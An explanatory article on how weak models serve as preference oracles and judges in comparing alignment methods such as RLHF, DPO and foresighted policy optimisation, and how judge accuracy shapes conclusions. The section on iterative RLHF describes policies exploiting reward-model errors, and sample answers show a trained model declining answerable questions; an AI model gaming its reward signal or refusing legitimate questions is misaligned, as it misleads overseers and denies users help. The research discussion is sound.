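# Using a weak model as a preference oracle: how judge accuracy affects conclusions about alignment methods

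## How a preference oracle is used to compare alignment methods

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to continue text. This alone does not make its answers helpful, so developers add a stage called alignment, which moves the answers towards what people want. Most alignment methods learn from comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Researchers also need comparisons to find out which method works best, because the quality of a summary or a piece of advice has no unit of measurement. Human raters are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a model instead.

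A preference oracle is the model or function that researchers query in an experiment to learn which of two answers to a prompt is better. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) formally defines it as a function that takes a prompt and two answers and returns the probability that the first answer wins. Despite the name, an oracle's verdicts may be wrong. A judge is any model that issues such verdicts, whether or not the experiment treats them as the truth.

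### Preference pairs and scores

Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of the prompt *x*, the winning answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and the losing answer *y<sub>l</sub>*. The language model being trained is called the policy, written π, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it produces answer *y* to prompt *x*.

Many methods turn pairs into scores. A reward model reads a prompt and a single answer and returns a number *r*(*x*, *y*), higher for better answers. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

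$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a preference probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. This probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. Researchers train a reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y<sub>w</sub>*) − *r*(*x*, *y<sub>l</sub>*)) over the data.

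The formula assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* notes that real comparisons may not follow such a model. For example, preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no three scores can reproduce. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built four datasets of circular preferences in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. Bradley-Terry reward models predicted 50% to 63% of the verdicts correctly, where guessing gives 50%.

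### The methods under comparison

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three phases. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, train a reward model on preference pairs, and then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to adjust the policy until its answers score higher. The last phase includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model, the reference policy π<sub>ref</sub>. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable.

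Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best policy for the RLHF objective has a known formula. Rearranging that formula expresses the reward through the policy itself: apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of an answer equals β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)). The extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and what remains is a loss that researchers can minimise directly on preference pairs:

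$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each logarithm measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and an update raises the log-probability of the winner by 1 and lowers that of the loser by 1. The difference inside σ then grows to 0.2, and the loss falls to 0.60. The updates give the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks contrary to the label, and the loss does not distinguish correct labels from mistaken ones.

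Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed dataset, often of answers written by another model. Online DPO, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, gathers its pairs during training. In each round, the policy generates two answers to a prompt, an annotator decides which is better, and the pair is used for a DPO-style update (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, 2026). The updated policy writes the next answers, so the labels always apply to the kind of text the policy currently writes. The annotator therefore has to be available throughout training. Human feedback would be prohibitively expensive in this setting, as the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes, and Guo and colleagues used a language model instead.

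Best-of-N selection does not change the policy's parameters. The model generates N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Rafailov and colleagues used it as a baseline because it tests the reward model without the complications of reinforcement learning. They found that its benefit on dialogue levelled off at 128 answers, and they considered the method impractical because every query requires N generations. A judge that only compares pairs can also select the answer, through a knockout tournament with N − 1 comparisons.

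### Labelling, scoring and defining what is correct

An oracle can have three roles in a comparison of alignment methods. As the labelling oracle, it supplies the verdicts that the methods train on. As the evaluation oracle, it scores the finished models. It can also define what counts as correct, in which case the experiment has no higher standard for judging a verdict wrong. An oracle that has this third role and does not change during the experiment is called a fixed oracle.

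For the prompt "Write a note to my neighbour apologising for last night's party," the policy produces a plain two-sentence note and a long paragraph that ends by offering a gift basket. The labelling oracle assigns a probability of 0.7 to the paragraph being better. The paragraph becomes *y<sub>w</sub>* and the short note *y<sub>l</sub>*, and the next DPO update makes effusive apologies slightly more probable.

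After training, the researchers give the same prompt to two models, one trained with DPO and one with online DPO. (In a real study, they would use prompts held out of training.) The evaluation oracle compares each model's answer with a reference answer, which might come from the starting model or a human writer, and picks the better one. The researchers repeat this over several hundred prompts. A method's win rate is the share of prompts on which the oracle picks its answer over the reference, and the researchers rank the method with the higher win rate first.

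Suppose most people would have picked the short note. If human preference is the standard, the oracle mislabelled the pair and may have made the same error when it scored the models. If the oracle's label is correct by definition, there was no error, and the experiment measured how well each method satisfies this particular oracle. A judge's human accuracy, the share of pairs on which it agrees with human labels, is therefore different from its oracle accuracy, the share on which it agrees with a fixed oracle.

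Researchers usually compare alignment methods by win rate. Rafailov and colleagues reported win rates of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO against human-written summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the evaluation oracle. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that win rate is the only evaluation of a generative model grounded in the distribution of the preference data. Win rate still depends on who or what judges the outputs, and the proof does not establish whose preferences it should measure.

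Researchers differ considerably in what they use to label training pairs and to score the trained models, even within a single paper. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the training pairs and also served as the true reward, so they could calculate exactly how much reward each method obtained. For the Reddit summaries, they trained on human labels, scored the results with GPT-4, and then compared GPT-4's judgments with those of human raters. The second design gives better evidence of what people prefer, but it cannot give an exact answer because nobody has the true reward function.

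In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), a reward model built on Gemini Pro replaces human raters in both training and assessment. In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) had ChatGPT compare all 55 pairs of answers from eleven models to each test prompt, then tested their own system against the resulting "oracle" ranking. In their main runs, Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate candidates for training, judge the final results and also write example answers for the policy to learn from. They discuss this overlap as a limit on what their gains mean.

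A fair comparison of alignment methods also has to use the same oracle for every method. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) compares two alignment algorithms using the same preference model as the oracle, and compares preference models by changing the oracle while keeping the algorithm fixed.

### What "weak" can mean

In the simplest sense, a weak oracle is a small model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses DeBERTa-v3-large, which has a few hundred million parameters, as its deliberately weak judge, alongside reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and models from the GPT-5 family. A judge can also be called weak because it agrees poorly with people, whatever its size, or because it is less capable than the policy whose answers it compares.

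A judge's size is a poor guide to how often it agrees with people. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences outperformed the pooled votes of judges without such training. By contrast, the Gemini-based reward model in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* matched only about 75% of human labels on two standard datasets. That figure should be compared with how often people agree with each other. When Rafailov and colleagues had several people compare DPO summaries with PPO summaries, two raters gave the same verdict 65% of the time.

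Agreement with labels also does not establish how useful an oracle is for training. Zhang and colleagues trained two Bradley-Terry reward models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. On RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known better answers, the small model averaged 74.9% and the large one 90.6%. They then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, which started with a length-corrected win rate of 23.1% against GPT-4 Turbo. Under one algorithm, three rounds of training raised the win rate to 40.0% with the small reward model and 42.6% with the large one. Under another algorithm, the small model led to the higher win rate, 42.2% compared with 40.4%. These gaps are small and GPT-4 Turbo was the evaluation oracle, so the result does not support using inaccurate reward models. It does show that a 16-point gain in benchmark accuracy need not carry over to the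 policy.

The small reward model in that experiment improved the policy despite having only a quarter as many parameters. A judge that starts out equal to the policy can also help. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, trained a single 7-billion-parameter model to write answers and to compare them, then froze one copy as the judge and trained the other on its judgments. Their judges agreed with human labels on 66% to 68% of pairs. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to a standard baseline model in 45% of comparisons, against 35% for ordinary DPO. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports that, for models that read images, a 7-billion-parameter annotator that was the same model as the policy could also raise overall performance, although a 34-billion-parameter annotator gave more consistent gains across benchmarks.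 A plausible reason is that choosing between two answers is easier than writing a good one.

### The forms a weak oracle takes

The quickest oracle to set up is a chat model with a prompt that contains the question and two answers, labelled A and B, and asks which is better. Researchers can read the model's reply or use the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" as its next word, which also show how close the decision was. Chat models sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, so *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) queried its oracle, GPT-4o, with the answers in both orders and averaged the results. The same procedure can be used with a small model that runs on a single machine.

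A scalar reward model scores one answer at a time, so it needs no prompt template and cannot favour an answer because of its position. Ranking K answers takes K evaluations. Its preferences can never be cyclic, meaning it cannot prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is convenient for training, but it is wrong when the real preferences are cyclic.

The third common form is a trained pair classifier, which reads the prompt and both answers together and outputs which answer is better. The best-known small example is PairRM, which has about 0.4 billion parameters and grew out of work by Jiang and colleagues. They argued for reading the answers together because competent models produce answers that differ only subtly, and even people find it hard to grade such answers one by one. Comparing each of K answers with every other takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, or twice that if each pair is judged in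 both orders. Order matters here too, since the classifier may prefer a different answer when the two are swapped. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order during training to reduce this, but Zhang and colleagues report that such classifiers are still noticeably asymmetric.

### Why researchers accept a weak oracle

Cost is the first consideration in choosing an oracle. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), four annotators compared 250 pairs of answers. Judging the whole study by hand (five models, four methods, two baselines and 500 pairs for each combination) would have taken about 20,000 judgements. Large commercial models are cheaper than people but still expensive enough to affect how an experiment is designed. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) considered GPT-3.5 as a cheaper oracle, labelled 50 pairs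 twice with each model to check consistency, and chose GPT-4. It limited the number of evaluations because GPT-4 was expensive and slow.

A small local model can label preference pairs fast enough for a research group to repeat a comparison with different random seeds or settings, which human labelling would rarely allow. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, gives an example in which PairRM labels the pairs for online DPO of a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, and the whole run takes about an hour on eight GPUs.

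The last advantage of a preference oracle is repeatability. A frozen reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, and anyone who has its parameters can rerun the experiment. Prompted chat models come close to this. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), DeepSeek gave the same verdict on 95.8% of 48 pairs when the researchers asked again with the answers in the same order, and on 87.5% when they reversed the order. Repeatability doesn't make an oracle accurate, since a rule that always picks the longer answer is also perfectly repeatable. Some researchers add randomness on purpose. The simulated raters in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* draw each training label from the Bradley-Terry probability, so two queries about the same pair return the same label only about 62% of the time, much as they might if two different people had answered.

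## Choosing what the judge's accuracy is measured against

A repeatable oracle gives an experiment a stable standard, but researchers still have to decide what that standard represents. If the oracle defines what is correct, its accuracy is 1 by definition, and only the models that imitate it can be wrong. A proxy reward model is one example, since it learns from the oracle's verdicts and then serves as the training target. If the oracle stands in for people, its accuracy against human judgments matters.

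An oracle that always picks the shorter answer would often disagree with people, so its accuracy against human preferences would be poor. Researchers could still use it to test whether DPO or PPO learns a preference from fewer labels, because the rule is exact and anyone can check whether a policy has learned it. Similarly, experiments on how proxy reward models go wrong replace people with a fixed "gold" reward model and treat its preferences as the truth. But researchers couldn't use the shorter-answer rule to find out which method makes a chatbot more helpful.

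In some tasks the two standards nearly coincide. *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (Jang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) trains models that assign a category to every pixel of an image. Its oracle compares two candidate segmentations of a small region and picks the one that overlaps more with the dataset's reference mask. The final test measures the same kind of overlap on new images. The paper also reports checking that this rule is a faithful stand-in for a human annotator. Open-ended text has no reference mask, so a language-model oracle needs a separate argument for why its verdicts matter.

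### What a comparison can claim

If method A has a higher win rate than method B, the researchers could draw any of four conclusions. The table lists them from narrowest to broadest.

| Claim | What the researchers have to show |
|---|---|
| A beats B on this oracle | A higher win rate on held-out prompts, with equal access to the oracle during training and several training runs per method |
| A beats B on other oracles | The same ordering under oracles that make different errors |
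| People prefer A's answers to B's | Human comparisons of the two policies' answers, or a judge whose errors on each method's answers are known from human labels |
| A is better in deployed systems | Evidence from the model sizes, users, prompts and conversations of real use |

A claim about only one oracle requires no human labels. Such a result is legitimate but easy to overstate, since "DPO satisfies this reward model better than PPO" tends to become "DPO is better than PPO" in a paper's abstract.

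Researchers can score the same trained models with a new evaluation oracle to test whether the ranking depended on which oracle scored them. Retraining the models on a new oracle's labels supports a stronger claim, because it tests whether the method itself works when the preferences change. Rescoring takes much less compute, but it doesn't show whether the winning method would still win if both methods had learned from different labels.

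High average agreement with people is not enough to support a claim about which method people prefer, because a judge could agree with them on 80% of pairs and still make most of its mistakes in method A's favour. Researchers therefore need to know the judge's errors on each method's answers, or they can ask people to compare the methods directly, as AlpacaFarm did to test its simulator of human feedback. In deployment, users also write prompts that the benchmark doesn't contain, ask follow-up questions, and may value things that a paid rater would not notice in a single answer.

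Success on one row of the table does not guarantee success on the next. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) makes a similar point about judges. A judge whose scores correlate well with reference scores may still rank the answers to a single prompt badly, and a judge that ranks them slightly better than chance may still help little in selecting answers.

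### A one-billion-parameter oracle

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) is a recent case with a very small oracle. Gauthier and colleagues study a form of RLHF in which developers keep retraining the reward model on the policy's newest answers. The policy therefore influences the reward model that will later score it, but ordinary training ignores this influence. They argue that the policy can then exploit the reward model's errors and produce data that reinforce them. Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds a correction that penalises answers the reward model currently overrates and favours those it underrates.

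The first tests of FPO use simulations where a formula gives the true utility. In one, the policy chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space, and utility falls with distance from a known target. Ordinary training ended up away from the target, while FPO converged on it, with similar results over five random seeds. The formula doesn't need to agree with people here, because the claim is about a mechanism and the formula defines success.

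The language-model experiment is harder to interpret. The policy starts as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with about one billion parameters. A frozen copy of this model is the oracle and also writes a reference answer to each prompt. At each of 500 steps, the policy generates eight candidate answers to one prompt, each at most 32 tokens (word pieces) long. A selection rule chooses one candidate, the oracle compares it with the reference answer, and the reward model learns from that comparison. The policy is then trained to make the chosen candidate more probable. Standard RLHF chooses the candidate with the highest reward, whereas FPO adds its correction to the reward before choosing.

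The oracle does not receive a question about which answer is better. Appendix C of the paper defines its utility for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

$$U(x,y) = \text{clip}\big(5 - \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y \mid x),\; -15,\; 5\big)$$

where the loss 𝓛<sub>CE</sub> is the average of −log *p* over the answer's tokens, and *p* is the probability that the frozen model assigns to each token. Clipping keeps the value between −15 and 5. The constant 5 cancels when the oracle compares two answers, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference in utility into a preference. If one answer has an average loss of 0.8 and the other 1.3, their utilities are 4.2 and 3.7, and the oracle prefers the first with probability σ(0.5), or 0.62.

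This utility measures how predictable an answer is to Llama-3.2-1B. Predictability probably overlaps with some qualities people value, such as correct grammar and staying on topic. But it has no direct link to truth, so a popular misconception in familiar words could easily score above a correct answer in unusual ones. Because the policy starts as the same model, it could also raise its average utility without learning anything new about what people want, by concentrating on the text the original model was already most likely to write.

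Gauthier and colleagues describe the frozen model as both a "stationary proxy for human preference" and the source of "ground-truth utility scores", two roles that an experiment needs to keep separate. Neither the main text nor Appendix C reports how often the utility agrees with human preferences.

The two FPO variants in this experiment differ in how they estimate the reward model's error. The relaxed variant queries the oracle on all eight candidates. For each one, it takes the error to be the difference between the oracle's and the reward model's preferences between that candidate and the reference answer. The lookahead variant estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If the update lowered a candidate's score relative to the reference answer, the reward model had probably been overrating it. Lookahead FPO does not use the oracle to select answers, but the oracle still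 labels the reward model's training pairs.

The sign of the lookahead estimate matched the oracle's for 92.68% of 3,649 candidates, meaning the two agreed on whether the reward model was overrating or underrating the candidate. This agreement supports the claim that the lookahead variant approximates the relaxed variant's calculation, but it would be just as high if the oracle's preferences were absurd.

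For the final comparison, the trained models answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common falsehoods. Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, was told to reward factual accuracy and penalise confident falsehoods when comparing the answers. Relaxed FPO won 440 comparisons against standard RLHF, lost 256 and tied 121, a win rate of 63.22% excluding ties. Lookahead FPO won 242, lost 201 and tied 374, a win rate of 54.63%. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rates are 61.3% and 52.5%.

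These results are more informative than a score from the frozen Llama would have been, because Qwen is a different model from the labelling oracle and applies an explicit criterion of truthfulness. They are evidence that relaxed FPO's advantage carries over to one other judge. However, the paper does not report the average oracle utility of the trained language models, so a reader cannot tell whether FPO won by the standard that supplied its training labels.

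The evidence for lookahead FPO is weak even on Qwen's verdicts. Its margin is 41 questions out of 817, which gives a p-value of 0.029 in the authors' one-sided test and would give 0.057 in a two-sided test. Both tests treat the questions as the only source of chance, but all the language-model training used one random seed. Another run could produce different policies, so a small advantage could come from these particular trained models rather than from the method.

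The paper doesn't report Qwen's accuracy against human judgments either, so the design doesn't support a claim about people. Some of the sample answers suggest where people might disagree with a judge whose instructions focus on falsehoods. One question describes a federal state in the Gulf and asks, "It's called the United what?" Standard RLHF and lookahead FPO both named the United Arab Emirates, while relaxed FPO replied that it had no information about a matching country. When asked which vaccines permanently modify DNA, relaxed FPO also declined to answer, while the other two models correctly said that no common vaccine does. The authors selected these examples, so the examples don't show how often such refusals occur or how Qwen judged them. Human ratings would be the natural way to check whether relaxed FPO is more truthful in a useful way or just more cautious. On deployment, Gauthier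 and colleagues call the language-model experiments a proof of concept and note their limited scale.

### "Every method faces the same oracle"

Researchers can defend an untested oracle by pointing out that it treated every method alike. This defence has some merit. If the oracle is right more often than not, and errs equally often whichever method wrote the better answer, its errors shrink the measured gap between two methods without reversing it. A claim about the oracle's own preferences doesn't need this defence, because the oracle's choices are then the standard and can't be errors.

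Methods that use the same oracle can still differ in how much access they have to it. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, standard RLHF obtained one oracle comparison per step, or 500 in total, and used them only to train the reward model. Relaxed FPO obtained eight per step, or 4,000 in total, and also used them to choose the answers on which the policy trained. Its 63.22% may therefore reflect the correction for future reward-model errors, the additional information from the oracle, or both. A control could separate these effects by giving standard RLHF all eight comparisons per step as training data for its reward model, or by letting it select answers directly with the oracle's utility.

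Lookahead FPO had the same access to the oracle as standard RLHF, so 54.63% is the better estimate of what the method adds in practice, where developers cannot ask for the true preference on every candidate. Relaxed FPO beat lookahead FPO in 65.78% of their untied comparisons. The authors acknowledge that the lookahead approximation does not match the version with oracle access.

The defence also fails when the oracle's errors depend on the method. Suppose the oracle scores answers by how predictable they are under the starting model, as the frozen Llama does. Method A barely changes the policy, while method B moves it towards more specific answers that people like but the starting model would rarely have written. The oracle then penalises B for its improvement, even though it applies the same formula to both methods. Checking for this requires human labels on answers from both methods, with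 the judge's accuracy calculated separately for each.

### An oracle fitted to human labels

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, a 2024 study from Google DeepMind and Stanford University, reports more about its oracle. The study compares ways to choose which pairs of answers a developer should send to raters. Developers usually send two random answers from the language model. The best alternative in the study, double Thompson sampling, uses a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and sends two answers that each have a reasonable chance of being the best. The researchers used simulated raters because comparing these strategies takes tens of thousands of labels for each one.

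The researchers trained the Gemini Pro simulator on human comparisons that Anthropic had published. Its accuracy against human labels was 0.755 on the held-out helpfulness data and 0.748 on the harmlessness data. They used the much smaller Gemini Nano for the reward models under test because human preferences may be more complex than any model that learns from them. In the FPO experiment, by contrast, the oracle and the starting policy are the same model.

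Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many queries to match the performance that random pairs reached after 30,000. Since the simulator was also the judge, this result shows how quickly each strategy learns the simulator's preferences. It would be surprising if none of the advantage carried over to human raters, since the strategy does not rely on anything peculiar to Gemini Pro. But an accuracy of 0.755 does not establish that the saving with human raters would also be tenfold, and the paper's suggestion that efficient exploration could bring forward superhuman creativity by decades goes far beyond what the experiment tested.

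Oracle accuracy is harder to interpret because the simulator's labels are random. If the simulator prefers the first answer with probability *p*, two queries about the same pair return the same label with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The average repeat rate of about 0.62 (standard deviation 0.14 across queries) corresponds to a pair with *p* = 0.745. On such pairs, a reward model that had learned the simulator's scores perfectly would always pick the higher-scoring answer, but would match only about 74.5% of the simulator's labels.

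An oracle accuracy of 74% could therefore mean that the reward model imitates the oracle almost perfectly, if the researchers compared it with labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities, or that it makes frequent mistakes, if they compared it with the answer the oracle considers more likely to win. The simulator's human accuracy is similar, at about 75%, but it measures agreement with Anthropic's raters. When the researchers scored the finished systems, they averaged the simulator's probabilities instead of sampling labels, which removed the sampling noise from the win rates.

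### Combining oracle accuracy with human accuracy

Researchers often know how well a small judge or reward model imitates an oracle, and separately how well the oracle agrees with people. They can combine the two figures if they are willing to make an assumption about the errors. Let *a* be the judge's oracle accuracy and *b* the oracle's human accuracy. With only two possible verdicts, the judge agrees with people in two situations: the judge agrees with the oracle and the oracle agrees with people, or the judge departs from the oracle on a pair where the oracle departs from people. If the two kinds of error are independent, the judge's human accuracy *h* is

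$$h = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

For a judge with 0.90 oracle accuracy and an oracle with 0.75 human accuracy, this gives the judge a human accuracy of 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. The 0.025 comes from pairs on which the oracle disagrees with the human label and the judge disagrees with the oracle, so the judge matches the human label.

The formula can be rewritten as 2*h* − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1). The quantity 2*h* − 1 is the judge's advantage over guessing, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, and the formula shows that these advantages multiply. In the example, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which again corresponds to 70%. Raising the judge's accuracy against the oracle from 0.90 to 0.95 brings its human accuracy to only 72.5%, and even perfect imitation of the oracle would bring it to only 75%. Raising the oracle's own human accuracy from 0.75 to 0.85 brings the judge's to 78%.

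Real errors are rarely independent. Let *q* be the share of pairs on which the judge disagrees with the oracle and the oracle also disagrees with people. Then *h* = *a* + *b* − 1 + 2*q*, however the errors are related. In the example, *q* can be anywhere from 0 to 0.10, so the judge's human accuracy can range from 65%, if none of its disagreements with the oracle correct an oracle mistake, to 85%, if all of them do.

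Difficult pairs are one reason to expect some dependence between the errors. Suppose that half of the pairs are easy, with *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.95, and half are hard, with *a* = 0.81 and *b* = 0.55. The averages are still 0.90 and 0.75. If the errors are independent within each half, the judge's human accuracy is 94.1% on the easy pairs and 53.1% on the hard ones, or 73.6% overall. The simple formula is off by less than four points, which is tolerable, but the average hides the fact that the judge is close to guessing on half of the data.

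Jang and colleagues tested their method by reversing up to 20% of the oracle's labels at random, which made the errors independent of one another. The average improvement fell from 10.6 points to roughly 8. This is good evidence that the method tolerates careless annotators, but the test does not cover an oracle that makes the same mistake on every pair of a certain kind.

Two judges that each have a human accuracy of 70% can agree with each other on anywhere from 40% to 100% of pairs. Out of 100 pairs, each judge is wrong on 30. If they are wrong on the same 30, they agree on all 100. If their mistakes never coincide, they disagree on 60 and agree on 40. If their errors are independent, they would agree on 58, with both right on 49 and both wrong on 9.

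High agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate. A researcher who validates a small judge by comparing it with a large commercial model has measured oracle accuracy, with the commercial model as the oracle. If the large model's human accuracy on those pairs is unknown, so is the small judge's. Low agreement is more informative because it shows that the judges cannot both be highly accurate. If two judges agree on only 58% of pairs, one of them must be wrong on each of the other 42%, so they cannot both have a human accuracy above 79%.

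### Measuring human accuracy on the relevant pairs

A judge's human accuracy also depends on the pairs, so researchers should measure it on the kind of pairs that the experiment uses. For an evaluation oracle, these are pairs of answers from the trained policies. The 0.755 in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* comes from Anthropic's dataset, but in the experiment the simulator compared answers from Gemini Nano, one of which was the top-scoring of 100 candidates. Selection and training can both produce kinds of answers that are rare in public preference datasets. Researchers should check a labelling oracle at several points during online training, because the policy's answers change as it learns.

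The way in which researchers summarise agreement also matters. Landesberg studied a judge that scores single answers, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer separately from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores stored in an existing dataset. (The study takes those reference scores as given and does not reconstruct them from human votes, so it measures agreement with a reference and not strictly human accuracy.)

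Over all answers to all prompts, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47. Landesberg then subtracted each prompt's average from its scores, leaving only the differences between answers to the same prompt, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Most of the variation in the scores, 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference, was between prompts. Some prompts received lower scores for every answer, and agreement about those prompts raised the pooled correlation but doesn't help choose between answers to the same prompt.

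In an extreme case, a judge might give 90 to both answers to an easy question and 40 to both answers to a hard one. Suppose the reference scores are 0.92 and 0.88 for the easy question, and 0.45 and 0.41 for the hard one. The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores across all four answers is then above 0.99, although the judge cannot identify the better answer to either question.

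Landesberg also measured how the weak correlation affected best-of-N selection. Using GPT-5's scores to choose among four answers selected the best one for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about a quarter for random choice. The improvement over random choice was 21.0% of what perfect selection would have achieved. Ties caused much of this shortfall. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and two-thirds of the comparisons between similar answers were ties.

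Judges that compare pairs directly avoid many of these ties. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison by GPT-5 reduced the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. But direct comparison did worse than separate scores in a stricter test that included all pairs among four answers and counted all the tokens used. Researchers should therefore validate a judge in the format they will use.

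Pairwise verdicts do not entirely remove the pooling problem. Suppose people nearly always prefer method A's answers on programming prompts and method B's on poetry prompts. A judge that had learned only this pattern would agree with most human labels without being able to compare two particular answers. Researchers can look for this by calculating accuracy separately for different kinds of prompts and by including pairs in which both answers come from the same policy.

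How much this matters depends on the oracle's role. Landesberg notes that aggregate agreement can be appropriate when the aim is to rank whole systems over many prompts. Evaluation oracles are used for this purpose, and their mistakes on individual prompts are tolerable if they do not favour one method. A labelling oracle supplies a training signal for each pair, and a best-of-N selector chooses an answer for each prompt, so both must be able to distinguish between answers to the same prompt.

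### Quality gaps and answer order

Judges are much more accurate when the two answers differ widely in quality. In Landesberg's direct comparisons, GPT-5 agreed with the reference on 66.3% of pairs with a small quality gap and 94.1% of pairs with a large one. A test set can therefore make almost any judge look good if it contains enough easy pairs. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the benchmark, the same judge's agreement on which of two answers was better, excluding ties, rose from 67.6% to 88.2%, and the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although its performance on the original pairs had not changed.

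A judge's accuracy on a validation set can overstate its accuracy in a comparison of alignment methods, because two well-trained policies that started from the same model often produce similar answers. A judge that is right on 66.3% of pairs with a small gap in quality and 94.1% of pairs with a large one would be 80.2% accurate on a validation set with equal numbers of each. If small gaps make up 90% of the pairs in the actual comparison, its accuracy there would be 69.1%. Reporting accuracy by gap size lets readers make this adjustment. When several human raters label each pair, the share who chose the winning answer is a simple measure of the gap.

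Researchers should also query the judge with the answers in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer has an accuracy of 50% if the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, but 70% if it comes first in 70% of them. Reversing every pair exposes this bias. Gauthier and colleagues chose one random order for each prompt. This prevents a preference for the first position from systematically helping one method, but the preference still adds noise to the result, and using only one order doesn't show how often a verdict depends on it.

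Better judges may still have this bias. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared six models as judges of computer-generated graphic designs. The models that responded more to the designs' content also tended to show a stronger position bias. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a reason to measure both properties instead of inferring one from the other.

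### The ceiling set by human disagreement

People disagree, so even an ideal judge will not match every human label. The rate at which two people agree is a natural point of comparison, but a judge that always gives the majority's verdict can agree with individual people more often than that.

Let *A* be the probability that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a pair, averaged over the pairs, and assume that they judge independently. If every pair is equally contentious and the majority verdict has a share *m* of raters behind it, then *A* = *m*² + (1 − *m*)². This is the formula for repeated labels from the Gemini simulator, with different people in place of repeated queries. Solving it for *m* gives the highest accuracy that any judge could achieve against the label of one random rater:

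$$m = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

Rafailov and colleagues found that two raters agreed 65% of the time when comparing DPO and PPO summaries. If all pairs were equally contentious, this would imply a ceiling of about 77% on a judge's accuracy against a single rater. If some pairs are more contentious than others, the ceiling is lower. In the extreme case where everyone agrees on 30% of pairs and opinion is evenly split on the rest, two raters still agree 65% of the time, but no judge can do better than 65% against a single rater. The true ceiling therefore lies between 65% and 77%, so a judge with a human accuracy of 70% on those summaries might be close to the best possible or not especially good.

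Labels from several raters can narrow this range, because they show which pairs people disagree on. Zhu and colleagues had panels of five professional designers rank images from four generators. None of the nine existing models they tested exceeded 0.55 agreement with the panel majority, while a small network trained on the designers' choices reached 0.611. A perfect score would be 1, but they put the ceiling for a single human rater at 0.741. Guessing would give 0.5, so the trained network covered about 46% of the distance from guessing to that ceiling.

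These figures apply to graphic design, not text. Even within the dataset, the designers' rankings for typography and spatial accuracy contained about twice as much consistent signal as those for colour harmony. The ceiling depends on the question raters answer, so researchers need to estimate it with the same question, and preferably the same pairs, that they use to test the judge.

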